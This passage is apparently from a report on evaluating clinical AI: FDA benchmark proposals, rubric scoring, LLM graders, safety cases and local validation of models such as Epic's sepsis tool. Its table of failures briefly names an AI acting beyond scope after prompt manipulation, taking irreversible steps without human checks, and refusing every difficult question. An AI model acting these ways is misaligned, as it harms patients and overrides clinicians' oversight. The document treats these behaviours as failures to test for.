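Risk is highest in the corner of the grid where both are high, but the grid does not show whether the chest pain adviser or the strep prescriber is riskier. Covington points out that the FDA does not specify how much evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. Makers can therefore work out roughly where their product belongs on the grid, but not what they would have to prove.

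They also cannot lower a product's position just by changing its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may direct action even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A conversation can also start with general information and gradually turn into instructions. The FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer.

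The independence axis is based on the assumption that human supervision makes a function safer. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to an engineering standard that weighs the probability of harm against its severity, with less oversight meaning a higher probability. But Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's view that human oversight may worsen results as models become more accurate. If Emanuel is right about a particular task, making it autonomous could lower the risk. Regulators would need evidence on the task itself, as well as the grid, to determine this.

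### Ten elements of a benchmark

A device's maker would place it on the grid, then test it on a benchmark. The paper proposes ten elements, and makers would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The examples of failure below are based on Innolitics' account of what the FDA wants tested.

| Group | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
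| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving advice outside the intended use after a user manipulates the prompt |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Presenting outdated or contested information as certain |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Missing a dangerous drug interaction |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Settling on a diagnosis before asking an obvious question |
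| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | Ignoring kidney function when calculating a dose |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Using language the patient cannot follow |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Giving a different answer when the question is reworded |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Doing worse with some dialects or accents |
| Agentic | Planning and carrying out several steps | Taking an irreversible step without checking with a human |

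Too much caution is also a failure. A device that sent every patient to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would cause needless anxiety and fill beds that other patients need. A device that refused every difficult question would stay within its scope but be useless. A benchmark therefore needs cases where the patient should stay at home as well as cases where the patient should call an ambulance.

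Under the paper's proposal, makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Lenz objects that the paper never explains where the pass marks should come from, and argues that this question should come before any discussion of how to test. Lenz also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. That seems fair, although a list of specific failures is more useful to makers than a general instruction to validate.

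### Why the finished product takes the exam

The FDA would test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model alone. The FDA noted in 2024 that the firm that turns a foundation model into a medical product is usually not the model's developer. What that firm adds can change the product's answers. If one product searches current guidelines and another searches guidelines from five years ago, the same model may recommend different drugs in each. A filter could also block a correct overdose warning because it mentions a lethal quantity.

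A maker who advertises that a product runs on a model with a high exam score is making a claim about one component of that product. The score is still some evidence about the product, since a product built on a model that lacks basic medical knowledge is unlikely to be good. The model's developer could also give the FDA confidential information about the model in a voluntary master file, but the file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

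Bergman similarly criticizes a 2026 White House order on reviewing powerful models before release, because such a review examines the model, while the risk to patients arises where it is deployed.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmark cases are artificial or selected, so the FDA would follow benchmark tests with "clinical confirmation" under real or realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five forms of this, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. They are easiest to compare using a single product, such as a chatbot that asks people about chest pain and advises them where to seek care.

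1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the chatbot on stored messages from real patients and compares its advice with what they turned out to have. Synthetic cases can fill gaps where data are thin. This is cheap, but the patients were answering someone else's questions, so the records may lack the answer to a question the chatbot would have asked.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The chatbot runs on live cases while the clinic hides its output from everyone giving care. The mix of patients is now realistic, but because the patients never see its questions, they cannot answer them.
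3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients, as they do in medical schools. They can respond to anything the chatbot asks, which makes this a better test of conversation than shadow deployment. But an actor with a script may describe chest pain more clearly than a frightened person would.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the chatbot's handling of real cases, sometimes without knowing whether the advice came from a person or the software.
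5. **A prospective study.** Patients use the chatbot and researchers follow what happens to them, in some cases with random assignment.

The FDA's view differs from that of Abulibdeh and colleagues mainly in that it would not require a prospective study for every device. Skipping such a study can mean missing a result like that of the Kenyan trial, which could not show that patients recovered better with AI Consult, even though the tool would probably have done well at clinician adjudication.

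Confirmation also needs a standard to measure against. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the paper suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". A panel has time to discuss a case and will often do better than its average member, so a device could match the median clinician and still fall well short of the panel. For a tool that advises clinicians, the FDA raises the possibility of testing the clinician and device together. It also asks how large these studies should be, which Lenz expects to be hard to answer.

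### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Most of the ten elements call for open-ended answers, which can't be marked with an answer key. Developers increasingly score them with a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer to one case should or should not contain. A well-known example is HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is its successor for professional use. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses it alongside other benchmarks, describes it as having 525 cases, each asking for the next reply in a conversation between a clinician and a model. The conversations cover care advice, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each case over three rounds.

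Rubrics of this kind usually give each criterion a number of points, with negative points for harmful content. The score is:

score = points from all criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points

Suppose a clinician asks whether a woman with a bladder infection can take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Her record shows that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and that her kidneys work very poorly. A model replies that this antibiotic can cause bleeding in people on warfarin, asks about allergies, suggests nitrofurantoin instead, and advises a blood-clotting test within a few days. An invented rubric for the case might give this result:

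| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the antibiotic raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Names an antibiotic that suits both the warfarin and her kidneys | +6 | No | 0 |
| Cites her poor kidney function | +5 | No | 0 |
| Advises a clotting test within a few days | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Asks about drug allergies | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends nitrofurantoin, which is unsuitable with such poor kidney function | −7 | Yes | −7 |

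The positive points add up to 25 and the answer earns 7, so it scores 28%. Without the last criterion it would have scored 14 out of 25, or 56%, despite recommending an unsuitable drug. A rubric only penalises mistakes that its writers thought of. For safety-critical decisions, *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) therefore requires a criterion checking that a particular dangerous recommendation is absent. It also requires every criterion to have a yes-or-no answer and refer to actual values in the record. However, a language model drafts the criteria in that benchmark, so clinicians would need to check that the criteria cover the right dangers.

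The scoring rule matters too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, has 30 physician-curated criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. This prevents a model from earning a respectable average from many poor answers. For systems that act as well as write, PhysicianBench, another of the benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, combines a rubric with an automatic check of the patient's record, and a run succeeds only if it passes both.

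Longer answers can also score better simply because they mention more things. *HealthBench Professional* adjusts its scores for length to counter this. Without this adjustment, a doctor who gave the right advice in two sentences could score lower than a model that wrote a page.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat physicians on this benchmark, even though the physicians had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI had chosen cases that were hard for its own models, which if anything should have favoured the physicians, but it also designed the benchmark used to evaluate its own product. The FDA's paper suggests that adjudicators should be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled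 Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether outside bodies could maintain the test sets. Those bodies could also keep the cases secret so that developers could not train on them.

### Language models as adjudicators

Physicians cannot read every answer to every version of a model, so another model usually decides which criteria an answer meets. HealthBench used GPT-4.1 for this. According to *ClinConsensus*, HealthBench's developers then checked GPT-4.1's marks against physicians' marks. In the basic method, physicians mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the model's marks. Developers then compare how often the model agrees with a physician and how often two physicians agree with each other. If physicians agree on only 80% of criteria, nobody should expect the model to agree with them on 95%.

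A grader can agree with its auditors almost all the time and still catch no errors. Innolitics describes its own method for grading radiology software, in which engineers and radiologists audit a model's grades and expect to accept more than 95% of them. If 4% of the software's outputs contain an error, a grader that passed every output would reach 96% agreement. Auditors should therefore report the grader's sensitivity and specificity in detecting errors, with separate figures for dangerous errors. Because dangerous errors are rare, the audit sample should deliberately include many of them.

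Innolitics proposes that people label about 1,000 reports out of 10,000 and that a model label the rest. It has argued for such methods since 2024 and sells the service of building them, so it has an interest in the FDA accepting them. But the method does reduce human labeling, which would allow makers to test far more cases. The FDA's paper accepts in principle that a language model could serve as an adjudicator, provided it meets the same expectations of independence.

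Independence is harder to judge for models than for people. A grader from the same developer as the tested model may have learned the same error about a drug and mark it as correct. Even models from different developers learn from much of the same text. *ClinConsensus* uses two graders, GPT-5.1 and a smaller Qwen model supervised by physicians. When they disagree, a physician knows to check the grade, but their agreement is only weak evidence that a grade is correct if both could be wrong for the same reason.

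### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

An exam samples a few hundred answers, and the medical board infers the candidate's wider competence from them. For a human candidate, a lot of other evidence supports this inference. Someone who can work through a hard question on heart failure can almost certainly recognise the same question in different words, or notice that a patient has stopped breathing. The candidate also has a career to lose, and has spent years in training, where teachers would probably have noticed serious failings.

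A model with the same marks offers none of these assurances. The FDA's list of elements partly reflects this, because it includes repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the information. Examiners have little reason to check whether a doctor would change a diagnosis because the symptoms came in a different order. Testing a model for this helps, but the list can only cover weaknesses that someone has already thought of.

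AI's past results on medical exams also suggest caution. DHInsights reports that an early version of ChatGPT passed the US licensing exam in 2023, and few people would have let that version treat patients. Today's leading models would probably clear Bergman's threshold of the median candidate easily, so the exam would barely distinguish good systems from bad ones. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper recognises that public benchmarks have this problem, known as saturation, and also suffer from contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data.

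Doctors who are equally good on average make different mistakes, and a patient can ask another doctor for a second opinion. But thousands of clinics using the same AI product could all make the same mistake with the same kind of patient. A product that matched the median clinician's error rate could therefore still concentrate more of its harm in one group, such as patients who take a particular combination of drugs.

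Accountability can carry over to AI in part. Bressman and colleagues propose that the supervising clinician and institution be liable when the AI's licence is restricted or the task is risky, and that liability shift to the developer as the AI becomes more autonomous. Fines cannot deter a model, but the threat of lawsuits gives a firm good reason to find errors early. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the question of who is responsible "thorny". They doubt that licensing bodies could easily acquire the expertise to judge AI, and expect that some central regulation would still be needed to check for harms before deployment.

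### Supervised practice

Advocates can reply that nobody licenses a doctor on exam results alone. During supervised work, real patients ask questions that no examiner thought of, and reviewers see how the system handles missing records and confused accounts. A licence limited to the tasks and setting in which the AI practised also requires a much smaller inference than one from an exam to all of medicine.

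How much clinician review helps depends on the number of cases. If clinicians review 1,000 cases, a failure that affects one patient in 100 should appear about ten times, but one that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The same is true when examining a human resident, but a resident's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, while an AI system's can affect patients wherever the system is used.

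Supervisors also need time to do the job properly. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that asking overstretched clinicians to audit every AI output is not realistic in the long term. A fixed trial period is easier to staff than permanent oversight, but the rural clinic in Bergman's example has few physicians left, so reviewers elsewhere would probably have to read its cases. Emanuel's warning about clinicians overriding good advice applies less here, because reviewers who judge the AI's decisions for a licence can do so without changing them, at least for tasks where a delay in correcting an error would not hurt the patient.

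Updates are a more serious difficulty because they can change a product's behaviour overnight, whereas a resident who becomes a consultant keeps what they learned in training. A maker can quickly rerun a benchmark after each update, but repeating a supervised period could take months. If updates are frequent, regulators will be tempted to accept the benchmark alone, even though supervised practice is meant to catch what the benchmark misses.

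## The case for a written safety argument

A benchmark score is an average, and an average can rise while the most dangerous failures stay as common as before. A model that recognises the typical form of a disease may score very well even if it always misses a rare form, because few test cases include it. For this reason, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, NHS guidance for makers of clinical AI, warns that high performance does not equal safe performance.

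Safety engineers want the maker of a system to start by listing the ways it could hurt a patient, then argue, for each one, why the remaining risk is acceptable. The resulting document is called a safety case.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry and spread to railways, petrochemicals and the military, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, explain that regulators previously set technical standards, often after an accident, and firms showed that they met them. Firms tended to follow the standards mechanically without understanding their own risks, and regulators could not keep up with new technology. With a safety case, the firm must work out what could go wrong with its own system. This suits AI fairly well, since it is hard to write a technical standard for how a dosing model should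 behave with every patient.

### From hazards to claims and evidence

Kaas and Habli use the example of an AI system that predicts when an intensive care patient can come off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early or too late is dangerous. The top claim of a safety case might be that the tool is acceptably safe for advising doctors on this decision. The context limits the claim, for example to adults in one hospital's intensive care unit, where a doctor always makes the final decision. A hospital that wanted to use the tool on children would need a new argument.

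Below the top claim are sub-claims, each covering one hazard. The evidence in this table is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely calls a patient ready too early | Of 1,000 past patients it called ready, 40 needed the tube back within two days; the limit was 50 | Few of these patients had muscle disease |
| The tool rarely delays removal | It called most patients ready no later than their doctors did | The doctors may have waited too long themselves |
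| The tool gives no advice when data are missing | Engineers deleted each input in turn, and a warning appeared every time | A faulty sensor may send a wrong value instead of none |
| Doctors overrule the tool when it is wrong | Doctors rejected most of the wrong advice in a simulation | Doctors may be less alert on a night shift |

Writing down the doubts lets a reviewer judge whether they matter. A hospital that treats many patients with muscle disease would probably reject the first sub-claim, even though the tool met its limit. Engineers often diagram the whole argument in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation, so that reviewers can trace each claim to its evidence.

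Somebody also has to choose the limit of 50. Kaas and Habli distinguish the factual claim that a system meets its limit from the value judgement that the limit is strict enough. More testing can settle only the factual claim.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety case alongside the model. Before the first stage, the maker analyses the hazards of the whole clinical pathway, including the staff and the flow of information. One technique is to check each flow of information against guide words such as "late", "incorrect" and "omission". For the ventilator tool, the maker might use "late" to discover that the tool could rely on a blood result from before the patient got worse. The NHS guidance recommends involving clinicians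 at this point, because engineers are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly on their own.

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) sets out the six stages, and the NHS guidance adds healthcare-specific points to them.

1. Scoping: the maker decides which safety requirements the model has to meet and which fall to staff or other parts of the system.
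2. Requirements: the maker turns the model's share into specific requirements, such as a limit on how often it calls a patient ready too early. The NHS guidance adds a requirement on drift, so that the model either copes with unfamiliar patients or raises a warning.
3. Data management: the maker checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The NHS guidance warns makers not to assume that past records from the target hospital are unbiased.
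4. Model learning: engineers train candidate models, weigh trade-offs between them and choose one that meets the requirements.
5. Verification: engineers check every safety requirement with at least one test or formal proof.
6. Deployment: the maker and the hospital test the model within the clinical pathway and agree who will monitor it and who will manage changes.

Each stage produces part of the argument, and the parts together form the safety case for the model.

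Laher and colleagues compared AMLAS with the practice of two makers of healthcare AI tools. Both accepted the idea of starting from hazards in the wider system, but in practice they judged safety mostly by performance metrics. One, which makes a tool for reading mammograms, said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety. The other, which makes a tool for finding patients at high risk of needing emergency care, required an AUROC above 0.80, but a model could meet that requirement and still miss the patients in most danger. It also required that the tool miss no cases associated with extreme events such as death, which is much closer to a safety requirement because it specifies the harm. Two makers are a very small sample, and staff from both helped write the review.

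### The NHS clinical safety standards

England already has two standards that call for safety cases for health software in general. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains how they fit together. DCB0129 applies to makers, who assess a product's risks during design and update the assessment after changes and reported incidents. DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use the product, which assess its risks in their own circumstances. A maker's safety case can serve every buyer, but each buyer must also write its own. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, carry out the assessments.

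The maker's main documents are a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to record each hazard's detection, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, and to let reviewers track every update.

Sources differ on how binding the standards are. Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements, and NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* also says the law requires compliance. But NHS England's more detailed *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, so revised standards could oblige both health bodies and their IT suppliers to comply. NHS England consulted on a revision from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Focus groups it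 held beforehand identified AI governance as one of the main gaps.

Many organisations do not have the documents. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of the digital tools for which they received assurance data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. These figures cover all kinds of digital health tools, so those for AI could be better or worse. Organisations also seem to have counted tools differently, since three hospital trusts reported only three each while another reported 1,115. Without a safety case, the hospital has no record that anyone considered how a tool could fail, though the tool is not necessarily dangerous.

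### A worked example: the AI Clinician

Patients with septic shock need fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but doctors still debate the right balance. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40%. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, a proof of concept that recommends doses of both treatments. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* says they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, split into four-hour blocks. They used reinforcement learning, which favours choices that tend to earn a later reward, here for the patient's survival at 90 days.

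*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies parts of AMLAS to this system. It identifies four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. One is leaving dangerously low blood pressure untreated, which can lead to organ failure and death. The paper defines this hazard as giving no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour to a patient whose mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg.

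The safety requirement was that the model avoid such recommendations. The team retrained it with a 30-point penalty for every decision that met the definition, and did the same for the other three hazards. They then counted how often the original model, the retrained model and the clinicians in the records chose an unsafe option.

The clinicians left low pressure untreated in 15,630 of 29,089 cases (53.7%), and the original model did so less often. Across all four hazards, the clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original model 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians.

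That is a modest improvement. The other three hazards account for about 6,900 of the clinicians' unsafe decisions. If the retrained model did no worse than the clinicians on those, it must still have recommended leaving low pressure untreated in at least 40% of cases. A penalty discourages a recommendation without blocking it. The team also counted unsafe recommendations in the data they had used for training, so a count on new patients would be stronger evidence.

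Some of the decisions that the study labels unsafe may also have been right. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably include some dying patients whom doctors chose not to treat for low blood pressure, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If those doctors were right, the penalty trained the model to overtreat such patients. The retrained model did recommend low doses of vasopressors more often.

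A full safety case would also need evidence that doctors catch the unsafe recommendations that remain. Several of the same researchers tested this in a simulated intensive care unit in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They gave 38 doctors six cases each, with made-up AI recommendations. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for senior help count. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had no time pressure, so they might catch fewer errors on a real ward.

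The result may not apply to untreated low blood pressure. The clinicians in the records left it untreated more than half the time, and a doctor who would have done the same has little reason to stop an AI that recommends no treatment.

### Claims made on the screen

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case" for every claim that supports an important decision about a person, including claims that users take from the interface. The paper cites the use of health spending as a measure of health need, which is misleading when some patients have less access to care. A model might predict spending very accurately, and its documents might claim nothing more. But if the screen labels the result "health need", clinicians will act on a claim that the evidence does not support.

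Under the proposal, the institution has to explain what an output means, show that the data support that meaning, and justify applying it to its own patients. For an AI-written summary, this includes checking that the wording preserves the uncertainty in the record. A summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" would fail this check.

An assessor then decides how far anyone may rely on the claim. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or postpone it. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead, and the limits must appear in the interface and in staff procedures. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the use that depends on it and reconsider past decisions.

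The only example that Mukundan and colleagues work through in full is about hiring, and they acknowledge that the method's effectiveness still needs testing.

### When the argument is wrong

An argument can persuade people even when its conclusion is false. Kaas and Habli call safety claims "fallible knowledge" for this reason, and they note that researchers have documented fallacies in safety cases. For example, the claim that the AI Clinician makes "12% fewer unsafe decisions than doctors" may reassure readers until they work out how often it would still leave low blood pressure untreated.

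The maker also chooses which hazards the argument covers, writes the argument and profits if readers accept it. People who try to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough.

A bigger problem, which safety cases share with rubrics, is that nobody tests for hazards missing from the list. Festor and colleagues could define only hazards they could measure from the available records. They say a fully developed system should also address the hazard of giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. A reviewer could confirm every result for the four hazards in the study without learning anything about that one.

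Advocates of safety cases reply that someone independent should challenge the argument. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for doing this. An outside assessor interviews people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects, and collects the data, code and documents. The assessor then grades the process and the results at each stage of the system's life, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor can also give an overall verdict of inadequate access, so a maker cannot earn a good grade by withholding evidence.

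The researchers tried the framework on a tool for tagging business documents and a tool for allocating housing aid. Through interviews, they found problems such as a team that had not consulted its users properly and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". But the researchers did not collect information on how well either system performed, so they tested only part of the framework. It is still unknown whether an assessor would catch a dangerous dosing error.

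Six experts also gave mostly positive views after a ten-minute presentation, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors a university centre that partly funded the study. Large buyers such as the NHS could probably overcome makers' reluctance by refusing to buy systems that no outsider has reviewed.

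Makers can also state in advance what evidence would defeat each claim, so that bad news is harder to ignore. The maker of the ventilator tool could commit to withdrawing its first sub-claim if more than 50 of the next 1,000 patients whom the tool classifies as ready need the tube reinserted. It could also pay reviewers to look for groups of patients in whom the tool does worse.

For hazards that nobody listed, advocates rely mainly on updating the safety case after incidents, as DCB0129 requires. That works only if someone notices the incident. Oskrochi and colleagues mention an error in QRISK2, a calculator that estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke. After the error was discovered, clinicians had to review patients with incorrect scores going back seven years. A patient who has a heart attack years after getting a falsely low score may seem unlucky, so nobody reports an incident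 and the safety case stays the same.

### Whether safety cases reduce harm

The argument for safety cases rests more on reasoning than on measured reductions in harm. Safety practices have improved in industries that adopted safety cases, but Kaas and Habli point out that more proactive management and a stronger safety culture also contributed. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases. NHS England calls its two standards "instrumental" in identifying and reducing clinical risks, but offers no comparison between products that followed them and products that did not.

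The patchy compliance that Oskrochi and colleagues found would make such a comparison possible. Researchers could compare a product's incidents at hospitals that have written a safety case for it with those at hospitals that have not. They could not rely on reported incidents alone, because hospitals that write safety cases may also report incidents more diligently, which would make the safety cases look harmful.

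## The case for testing in each hospital

The evidence behind a safety case often comes from hospitals other than the one about to use the system. Advocates of local validation doubt that such evidence applies to the new hospital. They think a model's accuracy depends on where it is used, much as a surgeon's success rate depends partly on the patients, so each hospital should test a model on its own patients before relying on it.

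*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good result in one hospital shows only how a model performed there at that time. Patients and measurement practices differ between hospitals and change over time. For example, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (Piatek) reports that sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

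AUROC, like predictive value, can change from one group of patients to another, because patients who closely resemble one another are harder to rank. When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new data, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of that fall to the new patients being more alike.

Inconsistent measurement is a less obvious problem. In a study of women with ovarian tumours at 19 hospitals, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%, depending on the clinician. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses hormonal therapy as an input could therefore give the same woman different risk estimates in different clinics. A model trained on careless records can even become less accurate when measurement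 improves.

The combined effect can be large. Researchers tested a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. But results varied so much that a new hospital should have expected anywhere from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. A hospital that knew only the average could have lowered the model's predictions when it needed to raise them.

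Most models are never tested this way. Xu and colleagues found that external validation was uncommon in the 275 publications they examined, and only 20 reported an explicit analysis of equity or subgroups. Winkler and colleagues report that most models for predicting infection after knee replacement lack external validation, and *From bedside to bench* (2026) describes such validation as still relatively rare in biomedical prediction research. Even an externally validated model has usually not been tested in the buyer's own hospital. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) notes growing calls to test models at each site before use, with further checks afterwards.

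### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. The 33% sensitivity mentioned earlier comes from this study and applies to alerts at a score of 6 or more. The model flagged 6,971 stays at that cut-off. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have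 had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

Alerts are most useful for patients whom clinicians would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 with neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. By these figures, the model flagged only about a fifth of the patients treated late, compared with a third of all sepsis patients.

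Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

The figure of 183 is correct, but staff would have had to handle 38 flagged stays for each of those patients. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which covers every cut-off. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the chosen cut-off was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Epic's point about tuning is better, but it supports local testing,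 since a hospital can't tune a model without trying it on its own patients.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes partly from the change of hospital and partly from how each team defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh thought Epic had answered a less useful question, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

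Comparisons that use the same definition of sepsis at every site are better evidence that a model's performance depends on location. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used one definition in four US health systems and found that the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Malcom reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions (*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

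### Shortcuts

A model learns whatever patterns predict the answer in its training data, including patterns unrelated to the disease, which researchers call shortcuts. Suppose a developer trains a chest X-ray model on scans from two hospitals, and pneumonia is far more common in one of them. The model could score well by recognising the hospital, perhaps from the lettering in the corner of the image. This shortcut would also raise its score on held-back scans from both hospitals. Testing the model within one hospital would expose the problem, because every scan there has the same lettering.

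Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.78 on held-out scans. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the priority of the order and other details of how the hospital handled the scan, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Most of the model's apparent skill therefore seems to have come from differences in who the patients were and how the hospital handled them.

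Unlike lettering, the priority of the order reflects a doctor's judgment: doctors mark a scan as urgent because they already suspect something serious, and they are often right. A model that uses the order's priority is therefore partly reproducing the doctor's suspicion.

### Inputs that exist because a clinician is worried

Hospital records are full of such traces. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of care teams. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models performed nearly as well as published models that used full records.

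Using this information does not break the usual rules of testing, because a blood test order is already in the record when the model calculates its score. But the order is missing for patients whom nobody is worried about yet, and those patients would benefit most from a warning.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters for the original Epic model in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score, first from all scores, then from only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally from only those before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that often rises in sepsis.

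| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as patients picked at random. The loss matters in practice because in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria.

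The method may explain some of the fall. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, which left little time for a high score to appear, whereas a patient who never had sepsis or any of these orders could contribute scores from several days. For a similar reason, Yang and colleagues warn that such a fall does not directly measure how much a model relied on clinicians' judgement. The fall does show that the original model gave Michigan's doctors little useful early warning.

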